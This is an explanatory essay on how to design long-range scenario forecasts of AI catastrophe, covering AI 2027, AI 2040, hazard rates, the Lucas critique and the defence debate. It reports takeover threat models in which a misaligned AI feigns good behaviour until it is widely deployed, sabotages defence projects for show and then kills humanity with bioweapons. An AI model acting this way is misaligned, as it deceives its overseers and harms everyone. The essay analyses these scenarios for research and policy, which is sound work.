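# Designing long-range scenarios of AI catastrophe: what to hold fixed, what to let adapt, and how to treat rare events

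## What scenario forecasts of AI catastrophe are for

A scenario forecast of AI catastrophe is a written account of how AI development could lead to mass death or to people losing control over their future. It gives a sequence of events with dates, actors and causes, and its writers use it to judge how likely a disaster is and what would prevent one. Scenario forecasting was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote scenarios of the year 2000 in the 1960s, the oil company Shell publishes energy scenarios, and climate researchers use a shared set of social and economic scenarios as inputs to their models.

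Researchers began using scenarios to study AI risk partly because ordinary forecasting works badly there. A forecaster normally starts from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and there is no known case of a civilisation building machines cleverer than itself. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, points to a tournament in which superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting world events) and specialists argued about existential risks for months and still did not converge on AI. The group advises testing each strategy against several plausible futures and, where a strategy works in some but fails in others, forecasting which of those futures is more likely. The disagreement remains, because someone still has to choose what each scenario keeps constant and what it lets change, and people who disagree about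 AI will choose differently.

### The terms

A *scenario* describes a course of events that follows from stated assumptions, with or without a probability. For example, an AI company automates its own research in 2027, a rival follows within months, and neither stops to test its systems. A *forecast* gives the probability of an outcome, such as a 5% chance that AI kills more than a million people before 2050. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, such as a 20% chance of the same outcome if AI systems can do all AI research by 2030.

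The *baseline* is the scenario with which the writer compares the others, often one without new safety measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, uses "business as usual" as its baseline. According to MIT Sloan, the experts judged each of 24 risks under that scenario and again under "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective precautions.

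A *fixed assumption* keeps some feature of the world the same throughout the scenario. For example, the leading AI developers might remain private companies until 2040. An *adaptive assumption* lets the feature change in response to events in the scenario, such as Congress passing a licensing law after an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital network. Convergence Analysis points out that a feature one actor has to treat as fixed can be one that another actor can change. For example, a start-up has to accept chip export controls, but the US government can rewrite them.

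A *tail event* is a rare outcome with a far larger effect than typical outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic in a world where most AI incidents cause financial losses but no deaths.

### How much harm counts

"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues use a threshold of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, the threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defines large-scale misuse of AI as misuse that causes a million deaths, $100 billion in economic damage, or a shift of more than 3% in election outcomes.

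The death thresholds in these definitions differ by a factor of about 16 million, but three of the four use the same financial threshold of $100 billion, about what one very severe hurricane costs the United States. An event can qualify under those three by meeting either threshold, so the one that is easier to meet largely determines the probability. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills no one would meet all three definitions but fall far short of the fourth. Two forecasters who expect the same future can therefore report very different chances of catastrophe if they use different definitions.

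### Predicting, exploring and planning

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target chosen beforehand. They divided each category in two. Scenarios of what will happen are either plain forecasts or what-ifs that start from a specified event. Scenarios of what can happen explore either forces outside the user's control or the results of the user's own options. Scenarios for reaching a target either adjust present arrangements or replace them because they block the target. One study can contain several of these types. According to the paper, Kahn and Wiener would not have called a forecast a scenario.

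Whether an assumption is a mistake depends on what the scenario is for. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assumes that the British government does nothing new about AI. It describes five futures built from six uncertainties, including capability, security and global cooperation, and gives no likelihoods. It leaves out UK policy on purpose, so that a department can add its own policy to each future and see how it fares. A future that already included the policy could not be used to test it. The same assumption would be an error in a prediction, because Britain will surely do something before 2030, and it would make no sense in a plan, which has to specify what the government does.

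It is easy to mistake a test condition for a forecast. For example, a key finding of the Government Office for Science is that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harms "without government intervention". Quoting the finding without those last three words makes it read as a forecast.

Writers of exploratory scenarios also leave things out to keep the work manageable. For its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters, cut them to nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The team then discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It left a global economic crisis and a Chinese move on Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips out of the nine, classing both as upstream causes of things it already tracked.

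It also dropped the futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That seems sensible for a briefing to officials, but it means that the share of final scenarios containing a misuse disaster is not an estimate of how likely such a disaster is.

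### AI 2027, a prediction

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, was written as a prediction. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 to systems that do AI research themselves. According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the crisis comes when OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, cannot tell whether Agent-4 shares its aims, and has a Chinese competitor two months behind. OpenBrain can either continue and risk losing control of the system or shut it down and give up its lead.

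Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Writing forward in this way is attractive for prediction because each step has to follow from the one before, whereas a writer who starts from the disaster and works backwards can always find some path to it.

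The scenario has two endings, and they came about differently. The authors say that they were not trying to reach any particular outcome when they wrote the "race" ending, in which humanity dies. They then went back and wrote a "slowdown" branch, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful way for things to end from roughly the same premises. So the result came first in the second case, which is how a planner works, even though the authors say that the document is not a recommendation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the hopeful ending to a hail mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. I.e. it showed that survival was possible in theory and gave nobody a strategy. A reader who takes the two endings as equally considered forecasts is probably giving the second too much weight. (Critics have also disputed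 the scenario's assumptions about defence and industry, and forecasters have begun to grade it against events.)

The title has itself caused a misunderstanding. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. The *mode* is the single most likely outcome, the *median* has half the probability on each side, and the *mean* is the probability-weighted average. They coincide in a symmetrical distribution but differ when one side has a longer tail, as with arrival dates, which cannot be in the past but can be very far in the future.

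Suppose a forecaster considers ten arrival dates equally likely, with 2027 counted three times: 2027, 2027, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040, 2055 and 2090. The mode is 2027, the median is 2030, and the mean is close to 2039. If the last entry is "never" instead of 2090, the mode and median don't change, but the mean no longer exists. These statistics all summarize the same belief, so "they predicted 2027", although it accurately gives the mode, is a poor description of what the forecaster expects.

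The gap between the most likely outcome and the average outcome is much wider for harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that eight billion people die and a 99% chance that nobody does. The mode and median are both zero deaths, but the mean is 80 million. A scenario that follows the most likely course of events will contain no catastrophe, so it will predict the most likely outcome well but leave out everything that contributes to the mean.

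### AI 2040, a plan

AI 2027's successor, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026, the date of the report in Axios' *First look* (2026). The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, four of whom also wrote AI 2027. Unlike AI 2027, they present it as a recommendation of what should happen, and they consider it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

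Scott Alexander's post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) states the rule behind the story most clearly. Alexander contributed to both scenarios but speaks only for himself in the post. The scenario stipulates that the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI developments convinces the US government that it has lost control of events, and it proposes a joint regime to China. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.

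Assuming believable behaviour has a large effect on the plan. The authors assume that China may have hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips and may be training a military AI on them. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive, which is one reason the plan cannot simply extend the delay to fifty years. If the authors had stipulated good conduct for China too, that deadline would have disappeared and the plan would have looked easier than it is.

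The AI Futures Project suggests testing a scenario by asking whether its world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing. Many proposals fail this test because they have some country or company ignore its incentives for no apparent reason. Writing out the details also changed the project's own plan. The team wanted the two countries to agree to an early pause, then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist yet, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. Working backwards from a target outcome is a weakness in a prediction, but here it helped the team identify work that someone could start now.

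One complaint about AI 2040 is that readers can't easily tell which parts are aspirational and which are realistic. Mowshowitz attributes the complaint to Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan during its development, and says many others had the same problem. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, answers by pointing to a supplement that marks the aspirational parts. The distinction matters to anyone using the scenario as evidence. In the comments under Mowshowitz's post, a participant who writes as one of the modellers puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at about 50%. This forecast assumes that the two governments sign the deal, and the storyline follows the half of cases in which the deal holds. I see no inconsistency in recommending a plan with those odds if the alternatives are worse.

 

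### Why a longer horizon raises the stakes

Fixed assumptions do little harm in a scenario that covers two or three years, because most of the laws, companies and alliances of 2026 will still exist in 2028. The storyline of AI 2040 covers fourteen years and at least three American presidential elections, and the chance that all its fixed assumptions still hold shrinks with each year and each election.

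Small differences in assumed risk also compound. The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant yearly hazard rate *h*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Convergence Analysis gives the standard example, in which 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century. This calculation holds fixed people's ability to prevent the disaster. If people instead learn, so that the hazard rate starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance over a century is about 10%.

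| Period | Hazard rate stays at 1% a year | Hazard rate starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 14 years | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 9.5% |

Both columns start at 1%, and the choice makes little difference over five years but changes the answer more than sixfold over a century. The error can also go in the opposite direction, since more capable systems could raise the yearly hazard rate.

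Someone who builds or checks a long scenario meets the choices in roughly this order:

1. What the scenario is for, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.
2. Which organisations, markets and infrastructure stay as they are.
3. Whether developers and governments respond to danger at all.
4. What triggers a response, how long it takes, how much it lowers the risk and how long it lasts.
5. Which rare events the main storyline has left out.
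6. What probability each scenario deserves, and how to combine them.
7. How much of the expected harm comes from the rare outcomes.
8. Which observations would count against the scenario, and when to revise it.

Anything left out of the scenarios is also left out of the estimates based on them. For example, if nobody thinks to include a war over Taiwan, nobody will estimate its probability, and the calculation of expected harm will omit it, however bad the war would be.

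## Choosing which organisations and economic conditions to hold fixed

Every scenario keeps most of the world as it is, because nobody can describe how everything changes over fifteen years. This does little harm if the writer has chosen what to keep. But writers tend to make *structural assumptions*, which concern organisations, markets, states or infrastructure rather than AI capabilities, without noticing. Someone writing about a runaway AI system in 2035 may take for granted that three American companies lead the field, that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all the advanced chips, and that most adults still work for wages. All of this might be true in 2035, but the writer should assume it deliberately.

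A workable procedure starts with a list of the structures that the story relies on. For AI catastrophes, the list nearly always includes the number of leading developers, the supply chains for chips, power and machinery, the labour market, the capacity of governments to act, and people's defences against whatever kills them in the story. The writer then asks three questions about each structure:

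1. Would it change within the scenario's horizon anyway, even if AI stopped improving?
2. Would the scenario's own technology change it?
3. Does the catastrophe depend on it?

A scenario writer can hold an organisation or economic condition fixed if the catastrophe doesn't depend on it, however fast it is really changing. For example, the music industry may be unrecognisable by 2035, but an engineered pandemic would kill about as many people either way. If the catastrophe does depend on the organisation or condition, the writer can still reasonably hold it fixed when it is unlikely to change in time, as long as they state the assumption. But if time or technology would change it, the scenario needs to let it adapt, or at least needs two versions of the story.

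The table applies the questions to a story like the "race" ending of AI 2027, in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The answers are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Structure | Would it change by 2030 anyway? | Would the scenario's AI change it? | Does the catastrophe depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leading developers | Probably, through mergers, failures and new entrants | Yes, since AI that speeds up research can widen a lead | Yes, because a rival's AI could help people defend themselves |
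| Supply chains | Slowly, since factories and grid connections take years | Yes, if AI can design and run factories | Yes, because the AI needs power and chips once people are gone |
| Labour markets | A little | Yes | Yes, because machines must be able to do the work that keeps the AI running |
| State capacity | A little, through elections and budgets | Yes, in either direction | Yes, if a working government could detect or stop the attack |
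| Defences | Slowly | Yes, if defenders can use AI too | Yes |

The catastrophe in this story depends on every structure, and the scenario's AI would change them all, so the writer needs a reason to hold any of them fixed. The choices would be different in a story where a terrorist group uses an existing model to make a pathogen in 2027, because the labour market would hardly matter and public health agencies would probably have the same staff and equipment as they do now.

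### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 for holding nearly everything fixed. His method, which he called *nearcasting*, is to ask what people should do about transformative AI (AI that would vastly speed up science and the economy), assuming it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's.

Karnofsky's main reason for nearcasting was that many actions help under one theory of the future and do harm under another, so very little advice fits all futures. A nearcast at least gives definite answers, and the analyst can then ask how the real future is likely to differ and which answers would change. The analyst can also repeat the exercise every year, asking what to do if transformative AI is about to arrive, and perhaps learn from how the answers differ, whereas a best guess about a world thirty years away gives little to compare.

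He also thought that preparation matters most in the worlds that fit the assumption. If transformative AI comes early, the world will have had little time to change, and people little time to think. If it comes in 2050, the nearcast will be badly wrong, but people will have had decades to replace it.

Karnofsky's own nearcast followed a fictional company called Magma, whose leaders expect to build transformative AI within about a year. They can delay a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will release a less safe one first. AI already has many commercial uses, but economic growth has not reached 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Karnofsky pointed out that keeping the world this ordinary a year before transformative AI commits the scenario to a very fast transition, faster than he actually expected.

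Magma's room for delay is also out of date. Three years later, in AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave OpenBrain a lead of only two months. Both companies are fictional, so this difference isn't a measurement, but repeated nearcasts would reveal differences of this kind.

How much a scenario can safely hold fixed depends on when the crucial events happen, which nobody knows. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz covers a round of shortened forecasts from November 2026. He sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, though he puts full automation of AI research by then at under 50%. He rejects any plan that assumes more time than that or fails if things take longer. The same reasoning applies to scenarios. A nearcast suits the early dates and a scenario with changing institutions suits the later ones, so someone who is uncertain between them probably needs both.

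### The Lucas critique

The best-known argument against holding structures fixed comes from economics. In the 1960s, governments predicted the effects of their policies using statistical models built from relationships that had held in past data, such as how much of an extra dollar of income households spend. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such models were unreliable for this purpose because the relationships depended on people's expectations, which a new policy would change.

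The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In many countries, unemployment had been lower in years of higher inflation, partly because the inflation took people by surprise. A manufacturer who sees the price of his goods rise may think that demand for them has grown, so he hires. If he knows that all prices are rising by the same amount, he has no reason to. The relationship therefore did not show that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

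Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and half a percentage point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds it. For years everyone expects 2% inflation. An economist who studies those years will find that 2% inflation goes with 5% unemployment and 6% inflation with 3% unemployment. The government therefore aims for 6% inflation. Unemployment falls at first, but people come to expect 6% and write it into their contracts, so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. The economist's data were accurate, but they came from a period in which people expected 2% inflation, and the policy changed what people expected.

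Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what technology allows, and to work out from those how people will behave. This is harder in an AI scenario because the technology itself changes. But his warning that behaviour may shift when conditions do still applies. Suppose a scenario holds fixed the usual delay between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair, say two months, and gives attackers an AI that can exploit a new flaw within an hour. That delay dates from a time when most attackers were slow. Software companies facing faster attackers would have a strong reason to repair flaws sooner, and they might be able to use the same AI to do it.

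The critique gives a reason to examine past regularities, particularly those that held because people had no cause to act otherwise. It doesn't show that everything adapts, or that it adapts in time. For example, a company may want to repair its software within the hour and be unable to. Each adaptive assumption also requires a guess about how people will behave, which may be worse than the fixed assumption it replaces.

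### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has now passed, so the forecast can be checked against real population figures.

In the simplest model of a population, each person adds the same amount to growth, so the population *N* grows at a constant percentage rate. Biologists usually assume that this rate falls as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and crowding helps predators. That gives an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles fairly well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against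 nature, and a larger coalition might play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

growth rate = *a*₀ × *N*^(1/*k*)

Here *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be found from data. If *k* is close to 1, doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate. The population then reaches infinity at a definite date *t*₀, whereas a population that grows at a constant percentage rate never does. The solution of the equation is

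*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the year and *K* is another constant. The authors fitted this to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The typical error was about 7%.

The start of 1960 is 66.87 years before 2026.87. Raised to the power 0.990, 66.87 is about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.79 billion. At the start of 2020 there were 6.87 years left, which becomes 6.74 when raised to the same power and gives a population of 26.6 billion. The real figures below are rounded from United Nations estimates.

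| Start of year | Population by the formula | Real population | Growth rate by the formula | Real growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | just under 2% |
| 1994 | 5.64 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1% |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% | under 1% |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. Moving *t*₀ to the middle of 2032, the latest the margin allows, still gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number.

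The formula tracked population well for a long time. The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. Present estimates put population roughly level with the forecast that year. But the real growth rate was by then only half what the formula required, and falling. Checking the growth rate would have shown that the forecast had failed, even though population still appeared to be on course.

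The paper wrongly assumed that the link between population size and growth rate would hold. It treated the growth rate as a reflection of living standards, which was reasonable until the middle of the twentieth century. More people produced more technology, and more technology kept more children alive. Then richer and better-educated parents began having fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. Technology did, on the whole, keep feeding everyone, as the paper expected, but the paper held fixed how families would respond to prosperity.

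The formula could not have held until 2026, whatever families wanted. At the start of 2024 it implied population growth of 34% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have needed to give birth more than once a year on average. A scenario writer can make this kind of check without knowing how behaviour will change.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought population growth could be controlled, and proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to slightly more than two children, possibly through legislation or heavy taxes on larger families. Families have since come close to that size, mostly without such a mechanism. China and some other countries restricted births, but fertility also fell in most countries that never did. Channel 24, a Ukrainian news outlet, credits education, urbanisation and new ideas about the family, and concludes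 that human reactions and timely safety measures can change the course of AI as well. The population case doesn't really support that conclusion, because most parents who had two children instead of five were not trying to prevent a catastrophe in 2026. Their behaviour is much better evidence that social structures change for other reasons than that people act on warnings.

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) applies the same loop to AI. It describes how population growth and technology reinforced each other until population growth slowed and broke the cycle. Alexander suggests that AI might revive the cycle by turning money into researchers, in which case the limit on family size would no longer matter. But anyone who extrapolates from this cycle is again holding a relationship fixed, this time between money, computing power and discoveries, and should ask what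 would make it fail.

### Whether defences stand still in AI 2027

The most detailed dispute over what an AI scenario holds fixed began in July 2025 with Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027*. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they are. The scenario also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argued that a world able to develop those could probably also protect people from pathogens.

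In the race ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors. Buterin listed defences that people are already developing. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove germs from indoor air. With continuous testing, people could learn within hours that they are infected, and sequencing could detect new viruses. Better ways to stimulate the immune system would make people harder to infect.

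Buterin estimated that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning and quarantine by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give 18, within the 10 to 20 he claimed for the whole package. He concluded that no existing airborne disease could spread, not even measles. That holds near the top of his range but not at the bottom. When nobody is immune, each case of measles infects an average of 12 to 18 people by the usual estimate (its R₀), and an outbreak dies out if this number falls below 1. A cut of 18 brings it to between 0.67 and 1, but a cut of 10 leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8.

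The multiplication also assumes that the defences are in place everywhere and that they all work against this particular weapon. If only half of transmission happens in buildings with clean air, the air measures cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the whole package cuts it by 7.2 instead of 18. If the tests also miss the pathogen, their factor of 3 is lost and the package cuts transmission by only 2.4. That would still stop a typical seasonal flu, but not the original strain of Covid-19, which had an R₀ of around 3. The result therefore depends heavily on how many buildings get the equipment, which in turn depends on state capacity and supply chains.

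Buterin thought that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose, though he did not claim that people would win such a war. His calculation left out two of the scenario's other weapons, mosquito-sized drones and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but he thought neither could produce such a sudden, clean victory.

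His argument has three preconditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must provide some of the world's physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. On hacking, he expected defenders to win eventually, because developers with good enough AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. Part of his evidence, a trendline of falling bug rates from an AI-written survey, is weak. His better argument was that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario supposes. On persuasion, he wanted people to have their own AI systems, loyal to them, that could warn them of manipulation. It might be enough for politicians, officials and key company staff to have such systems.

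In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a friendly superintelligence working with a technology company could prepare quickly enough. But he thought no such superintelligence would exist, because by 2030 power would be too concentrated and any remaining competitors would be too far behind. Progress at that stage of the scenario is so fast that even a six-month lead is probably decisive. In the race ending, people also never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, which rules out the loyal personal assistants.

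If the only superintelligences are misaligned, they also design the defences. Kokotajlo expected them to fund protective projects for show while neglecting the few that would stop them. He compared this to OpenAI, which could do more to prevent a concentration of power but attracts little suspicion for not doing so, because people disagree about what it should do.

Several readers disputed this in the comments under Kokotajlo's post. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could transform the economy, thought sabotage would be risky for the AI. The company could ask it for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for their own fifty, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had imagined that its leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were worried. Davidson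 also disputed the importance of a six-month lead, because taking over the world requires years of physical building, which leaves time for someone six months behind to put up defences.

Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than a clean biological strike, and said the authors had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He agreed that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence, and that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI and hoping it is well-behaved. He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expected that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months.

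In AI 2027, defences stay weak because one developer has pulled ahead and its AI is in charge of them, though the story doesn't say so explicitly. Buterin's disagreement with the scenario is therefore mostly about how many leading developers there are and how far apart they are. His critique is strongest if several companies stay close together, and much weaker in the scenario's "race" ending.

But having several developers might not be enough. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems might all go wrong in the same way.

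Some people hold competition fixed to argue that AI poses no danger. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, but thinks that a market in which somebody must pay for every data centre will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. The market may do so, but a probability of zero requires certainty that it will survive for 24 years alongside a technology he expects to transform nearly everything else. If AI systems come to run companies, an AI could be the one paying for the data centres.

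### Whether industry changes too fast

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, makes nearly the opposite complaint about AI 2027 in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He accepts that superintelligence is possible and that it could have the wrong goals. But he objects that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the extinction itself.

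Kaveh argues that those paragraphs treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked. He thinks the authors assume that a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Moving enough material around the planet to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner. He also rejects the comparison with chess, where we can be sure that the stronger player will win even if we can't predict how, because chess players don't have to mine materials or wait for them to be shipped.

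*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, makes a similar argument from environmental forecasts. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers on how technologies spread in practice. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones. That is a reason to ask in detail how a disaster would happen, but it can't settle whether superintelligence would be an exception.

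*How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, answers part of Kaveh's complaint. It accepts that an AI that killed everyone at once would probably destroy itself, because the power stations would stop. In AI 2027, the AI avoids this by waiting. It behaves well, companies and governments deploy it everywhere, and it takes over most jobs, while the remaining human workers rely on it for advice. On this account, people give the AI control of the existing industrial economy, so it doesn't need to build a second one in secret.

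This deals with secrecy better than with speed. People still have to build the robots and factories, or let the AI build them, and AI 2027 allows only a few years for this. The scenario in *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* would work just as well if it were set in 2045. Slow construction by itself would only postpone the catastrophe, but the delay matters a great deal because it would give people more time to notice that something is wrong and to install Buterin's filters.

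A related post, *My AI Opinions*, separates intelligence from industry by defining a gap between human-level AI and an AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year if it had independent control of things like labs and factories. A scenario needs separate dates for when AI gains that ability, when it gets control of the factories, and when there are enough of them. AI 2027 puts all three within a few years of each other, but someone who accepts its first date can still reject the others.

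Buterin and Kaveh can also both be right. Buterin wants faster defences and Kaveh wants slower factories, but both object to a scenario in which one side builds very fast and the other hardly builds at all. A scenario in which robots can cover the prairies with solar panels by 2030 should presumably let contractors install air filters by then. If the filters would take until 2040, the solar panels probably would too. A writer who gives the two sides different speeds needs to explain the difference, as Kokotajlo did.

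Current growth suggests how fast AI infrastructure can expand before any superintelligence helps. Mint's *Going to be nuts! Elon Musk warns of massive AI cash crunch* (2026) reports that, according to the International Energy Agency, the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. S&P Global expects the United States and Canada to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, compared with about 8 in 2026, even though power shortages, slow grid connections and local opposition are complicating the work. This is much faster than most heavy industry grows, but still far from instantaneous.

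A scenario that extends this growth to 2030 also assumes that somebody keeps paying for it. In November 2026 Elon Musk warned that the industry might need hundreds of billions of dollars in additional working capital in 2027, because companies pay for equipment months before it earns anything. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Data Centre Delays Could Leave AI Firms Short* (2026) notes that he gave no calculation. The International Energy Agency expects major data-centre operators to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. If all of that spending took three months longer to produce revenue, the companies would have an extra $175 billion tied up. Not all of it would be late, but spending will probably be higher in 2027, so Musk's figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

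The day before Musk's warning, the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and closed more than 10% below its recent peak. IBTimes UK also points out that a fall of that size doesn't prove a bubble has burst. But investors can change their minds within weeks, and they could do so several times in a scenario that runs to 2040. The simplest way to handle this is to write one version in which investment continues and another in which it stops for three years, then check whether the catastrophe disappears or only happens later.

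### When the change in institutions is the catastrophe

A wrong fixed assumption can make a disaster look more or less likely, as in the disputes over AI 2027, or hide it completely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe in which people lose control because the economy, the state and culture stop needing them, without an AI attack or any single event that marks the loss.

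The argument is that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. A government that treats its citizens very badly risks strikes, emigration, tax evasion and mutiny. If AI does the work, pays most of the taxes (through the companies that own it) and staffs the army and the civil service, these threats lose their force. Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI even if everyone would prefer otherwise, because a company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty will lose business to one that doesn't.

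The changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money lobbying for rules that favour more automation. A government that depends on those companies for revenue has reason to agree, and AI-written media may persuade the public that more automation is good for them.

Suppose that in 2026 a country gets 80% of its tax revenue from people's work and 20% from company profits, and that by 2040 the shares have reversed. The country still has a parliament, courts and regular elections, but a general strike that could have cut off most of the government's tax revenue in 2026 would now cut off a fifth at most. A scenario writer who held "democratic government" fixed because those institutions survived would overlook how much less the government depends on its workers, which is the change the scenario should examine.

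Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. Many of them get little of their revenue from taxing their citizens, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in the 1960s, and it remained one and put much of the money into a public fund. So a state doesn't have to abandon its citizens when it stops depending on their taxes. Norway still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and do most of its other work, though, and it wouldn't need them for that in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe.

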